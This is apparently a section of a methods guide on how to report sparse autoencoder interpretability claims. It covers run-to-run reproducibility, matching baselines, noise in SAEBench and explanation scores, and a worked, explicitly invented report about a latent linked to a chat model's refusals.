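To judge a claim about a latent, readers need to know how many dictionaries the researchers trained, what differed between them and what happened in the runs that disagreed. Researchers already have most of this information when they write the paper, and it fits in one table.

### What to state

| Item | What to write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence and its type: direction, feature, complete list, absence, circuit or detector | Readers take the effect of a direction as proof of a feature |
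| Runs | Number of runs, tokens in each, and whether the seed, data order and data sample changed | A match comes from shared starting weights, or a miss from short training |
| Dictionaries | Design, layer, every width, and the measured L0 of each run | A latent that split looks like one that vanished |
| Matching | Pairing method, directions compared, threshold and null baseline | Percentages from two papers look comparable when they are not |
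| Reappearance | Matches out of the number of other runs, the interval, and the best similarity in each run | "Found in every run" means two runs |
| Interventions | The effect in each run, beside random latents and a supervised direction | An average hides a run with no effect |
| Controls | The result of each, and which ones nobody ran | The latent responds to a word that accompanies the concept |
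| Failures | Excluded runs, latents tried earlier, and checks added after seeing the results | Readers cannot allow for selection |
| Release | SAE weights, seeds, latent numbers, test texts and code | Nobody can try another matching rule |

Jedryszek and Crook set a useful example for the matching row. They report the average best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that also pass the stricter rule on both encoder and decoder. Readers can then see how much the result depends on the rule.

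Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability claims that other researchers can refute and reproduce. Doing either depends on what is released with the claim. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) derives all its random choices from one master seed. It publishes the plan written before the experiments, the code, the results for each setting, and hashes that let others confirm they have regenerated the same data. It also releases some initial weights, which let readers measure how far each latent moved during training. But it says in one place that the release includes initial and final weights for all 200 training runs, and in another that it includes weights for selected settings only. A list of the released files would show which description is correct.

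Papers that follow latents through fine-tuning should also report how far the latents move when only the SAE is retrained, beside the movement between checkpoints. Researchers often train an SAE at each checkpoint of the language model, starting from the previous SAE, and this retraining moves the latents even when the model hasn't changed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measures this effect by retraining the first SAE with the same recipe on the unchanged model.

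### Proposals for a standard report

Song and colleagues recommend that anyone who designs, benchmarks or shares SAEs report agreement between runs, measured by PW-MCC, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. For a single applied study with an established design, they accept that longer training or a wider search of settings may be a better use of compute. The paper should then list the missing PW-MCC score as a limitation.

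*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* asks for four kinds of measure together:

- reconstruction
- decoder matching, compared with random dictionaries
- agreement between activations on held-out text
- a check against known features or a downstream task.

The two proposals differ mainly on whether decoder agreement, which is all PW-MCC measures, is enough. Song and colleagues accept that consistency does not show faithfulness, but leave faithfulness to separate tests. The other proposal includes activation and downstream checks in the standard report and requires a null baseline for every stability score. Neither proposal explicitly requires the random-network comparison that Heap and colleagues want to make routine.

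For a shared SAE, the four-part report is better, because measuring activation agreement takes little extra work once two runs exist. For a finding about one latent, neither proposal is enough, and the paper also has to report that latent's own reappearance rate, with the dictionary's average for context.

The report should also state how long the dictionaries were trained. In Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which used a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between the decoders of TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Restarting dead latents raised the average best cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below the ordinary baseline, so a paper that measured agreement only at epoch 10 would have reported a temporary gain.

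Liu gives scores as multiples of the random baseline, which can mislead when networks differ in size. The arithmetic model ended at 0.73, or 2.44 times random. SAEs on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times random, but by the earlier approximation their cosine was lower, below about 0.6, because chance similarity is lower in that model's 1,024 dimensions. Printing both the score and its baseline is clearer.

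### Noise in benchmark scores

Papers often cite SAEBench scores as evidence of a dictionary's quality. Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The last column of the table shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must be to exceed the noise from the seed at the 95% level.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
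| One-latent probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| One-latent probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing, changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation between evaluations. Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers it. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3 standard deviations for three evaluations and 1.5 for five. The values printed in the paper, 1.6 and 1.0, are too lenient.

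Chanin's figures for a GPT-2 SAE imply that these thresholds are about 0.012 for explanations and 0.024 for one-latent probing on five datasets. The pooled dictionary of Gerasimov and colleagues gained 0.032 on explanations, well above the threshold, but its gain of 0.017 on one-latent probing is below the threshold.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. SCR ablates the latents linked to a misleading cue, such as gender, and measures how much less a classifier relies on it. TPP ablates the latents linked to one class and checks whether the classifier for that class loses more accuracy than the others. With 500 latents ablated, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained, so an untrained SAE would have scored better than a trained one. On synthetic data with known features and the standard 10 latents, TPP was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how well an SAE recovered the features. SCR ranked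 a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Rescoring one SAE does not capture the noise from training. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several measures, including one-latent probing on five datasets, a different variant scored best with each seed. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers who claim one design is better should therefore train several SAEs of each design and report every score.

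The score also has to measure the part of the latent that the claim is about. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a Gemma SAE, the probing score on a reduced set of datasets stayed at about 0.86 and the explanation score at 0.79, because both depend only on when latents fire. The causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A good explanation score is therefore no evidence that adding the latent's direction will have the described effect.

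### Noise in explanation scores

The score of a single latent is much less reliable than the average over a dictionary. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly scored samples of up to 267 latents, changing one step of the automatic explanation process at a time. The scores are detection scores, as for the Supreme Court latent. The intraclass correlation in the table is the share of variance in these scores due to lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means every latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means the differences between latents are mostly noise.

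| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Source of the texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four measures tested, but the ten or twenty latents that scored best on one draw overlapped little more than chance with those that scored best on another. Across all four measures, these choices together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE design did. For detection on Apertus-8B, the source of the texts accounted for 50% of the variance and the design for at most 11%.

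This does not contradict the low noise that Chanin found for automatic explanations. Chanin's score is an average over 1,000 latents, so most of the individual errors cancel out. Researchers can compare such averages if they use the same procedure, but one draw is not enough to support a claim that a particular latent scored 0.9.

Averaging several draws helps. If one draw has reliability ρ and the errors are independent, the average of m draws has:

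reliability = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

On Pythia, five draws would raise the value from 0.18 to about 0.52, and 14 draws would raise it to about 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues treat 0.5 as the minimum. They ask researchers to report the text source, how the examples were chosen, the number of draws, the explaining model and its version, and at least one measure of stability.

The study used one judging model and one layer per language model, and its variance shares are approximate. A low correlation between text sources may be reasonable, because a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. That would not explain a low correlation between different samples of examples from the same source.

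### Reporting each source of variation separately

Many findings depend on training a dictionary and then picking latents from it. If a result changes when researchers repeat both steps together, readers cannot tell which step caused the change. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) show how to separate the two in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They trained an SAE with 1,280 latents on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Each latent describes a set of clinical variables and the hours when they matter. A second network, the selector, ranks the latents by their importance for each patient's prediction.

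They retrained the dictionary with five seeds. Separately, they kept one dictionary fixed and retrained the selector with five seeds.

| What they retrained | Measure of agreement | Score | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Cosine between the variable weights | 0.735 | 0.029 |
| Dictionary | Cosine between activations over time | 0.731 | 0.398 |
| Dictionary | Correlation of activity across patients | 0.361 | 0.083 |
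| Selector | Overlap between the 64 top latents | 0.708 | 0.026 |
| Selector | Correlation of the rankings | 0.870 | about 0 |

The baselines matter because the two cosines look equally good. After rescaling so that chance is 0, agreement is 0.73 for variables and 0.55 for timing. The selector is fairly stable, since an overlap of 0.708 means two selectors share about 53 of their 64 top latents for a typical patient.

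Some details would make the table easier to judge. Yeo and colleagues searched for the best pairing of variable weights but drew partners at random for their baseline, so its value of 0.029 is too low. A fair baseline would run the same search on a random dictionary. They also report averages over "5 seed pairs" without saying which of the ten possible pairs from five seeds they used. When they retrained both steps together, they measured the ranking with a different score, so readers cannot work out how much each step contributed to the ranking's instability.

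The same design works for a language model. To study a rule such as "take the latent that best separates Supreme Court citations from other citations", researchers can draw new samples of labelled texts while keeping the SAE fixed, then retrain the SAE while keeping the texts fixed.

### A worked report

The following finding and all its numbers are invented. Researchers studying a chat model find a latent that fires on many of the requests it refuses. Their first draft reads:

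"The model has a refusal feature, which detects requests that it will refuse."

They then fill in the table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Latent 7204 is the model's feature for requests it will refuse (feature and detector) |
| Runs | Five at the original width, with 500 million tokens each. The four repeats used new seeds, data orders and random halves of the activations |
| Dictionaries | TopK, layer 14, k = 64. Five runs at width 16,384, and two each at 4,096 and 65,536 |
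| Matching | Nearest neighbour, with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7. Best decoder cosine by chance: 0.24, from random directions with the same covariance |
| Reappearance | 3 of 4 repeats, compatible with a rate from 0.25 to 0.99. Best decoder cosines: 0.93, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.52 |
| Other widths | At 4,096, both runs have a match. At 65,536, neither does, but groups of four latents fire on 90% and 87% of the prompts that activate the original, and on 4% and 5% of the others |
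| Ablation | Refusals fall by 9, 8, 10, 7 and 0 percentage points, beyond the effect of random latents. The mean is 6.8, with an interval of 1.9 to 11.7. The plan assigned 0 to any run without a match |
| Detection | The original latent fires on 71% of 500 refused requests and 6% of 500 answered ones, an accuracy of 82.5% |
| Comparisons | The best latents in three SAEs with frozen decoders reach 68% to 72%. A difference of means reaches 95%, and removing that direction lowers refusals by 31 points |
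| Changed inputs | The original latent fires on 93% of refused requests about violence, 38% of other refused requests, and 64% of harmless requests with violent words, such as "kill a frozen process" |
| Failures | Two other latents failed the detection test before this one. In the run without a match, ablating two latents together lowers refusals by 8 points, but the researchers chose them after seeing the result |
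| Not tested | Other languages and a network with random weights |
| Release | Weights and seeds of all nine SAEs, latent numbers, prompts and code |

The evidence supports a narrower claim:

"In four of five dictionaries of the same width, we found a latent that responds to violent content or wording, including in harmless requests that the model answers. Ablating it lowers the refusal rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The fifth dictionary has no matching latent, and dictionaries four times as wide divide its activity among several latents."

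The changed inputs rule out the original label, because the latent misses most refusals unrelated to violence and fires on many requests that the model answers. The new claim drops the idea that the model has a single feature, because one run has no match and the latent splits at the larger width. It keeps the ablation effect, which appears in every run with a match.

The two latents in the fifth run suggest that a small group of latents could have the same effect in every dictionary. The researchers could write down a rule for choosing the group and test it in new runs. Until they do, the result belongs under failures, and the recorded effect for the fifth run stays at 0.

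The abstract should also mention the supervised difference-of-means direction. Otherwise, someone who wants to predict refusals would choose the latent, although the supervised direction is more accurate and needs no SAE.

### With only one released dictionary

Someone who studies a published SAE and cannot train another can still write a useful report. It needs five entries:

1. **The exact dictionary.** Give the release, file name, layer, width, L0 and latent number.
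2. **A claim about the direction or detector.** Avoid "the model's feature", "all the features" and "no feature".
3. **The result on new texts.** Compare it with random latents from the same dictionary and with a difference of means.
4. **The controls on changed inputs.** These need no retraining.
5. **The missing repeats.** Say that nobody has tested whether the latent reappears. Check whether the release includes another seed, and do not count its other widths or layers as independent runs.

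An invented example might read, "In this released dictionary, latent 312 fires on 88% of our Supreme Court citations and 3% of other citations. Adding its direction makes the model write more Supreme Court citations. We did not test whether another training run would produce this latent."

A prediction of recurrence from neighbour crowding can be added, labelled as a prediction. It does not replace the statement about missing repeats.

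### Questions for a reviewer

- Which words in the title and abstract need more than one run to support them? "The feature", "all" and "none" usually do.
- Did the researchers choose the latent before looking at the runs that give its reappearance rate?
- What would the matching rule find in a random dictionary?
- Did the repeats train for as long as the original?
- Do the error bars describe variation between tokens, prompts or SAEs?
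- What happened in the run with the weakest result, and did anyone exclude a run?
- Does the latent do better than a difference of means and the best latent in a frozen SAE?
- Is any gain on a benchmark larger than the noise from rescoring and retraining, and does the argument depend on SCR or TPP?
- If an explanation score supports the latent's label, how many draws of examples went into it?
- Could another researcher recompute the main number from the released files?
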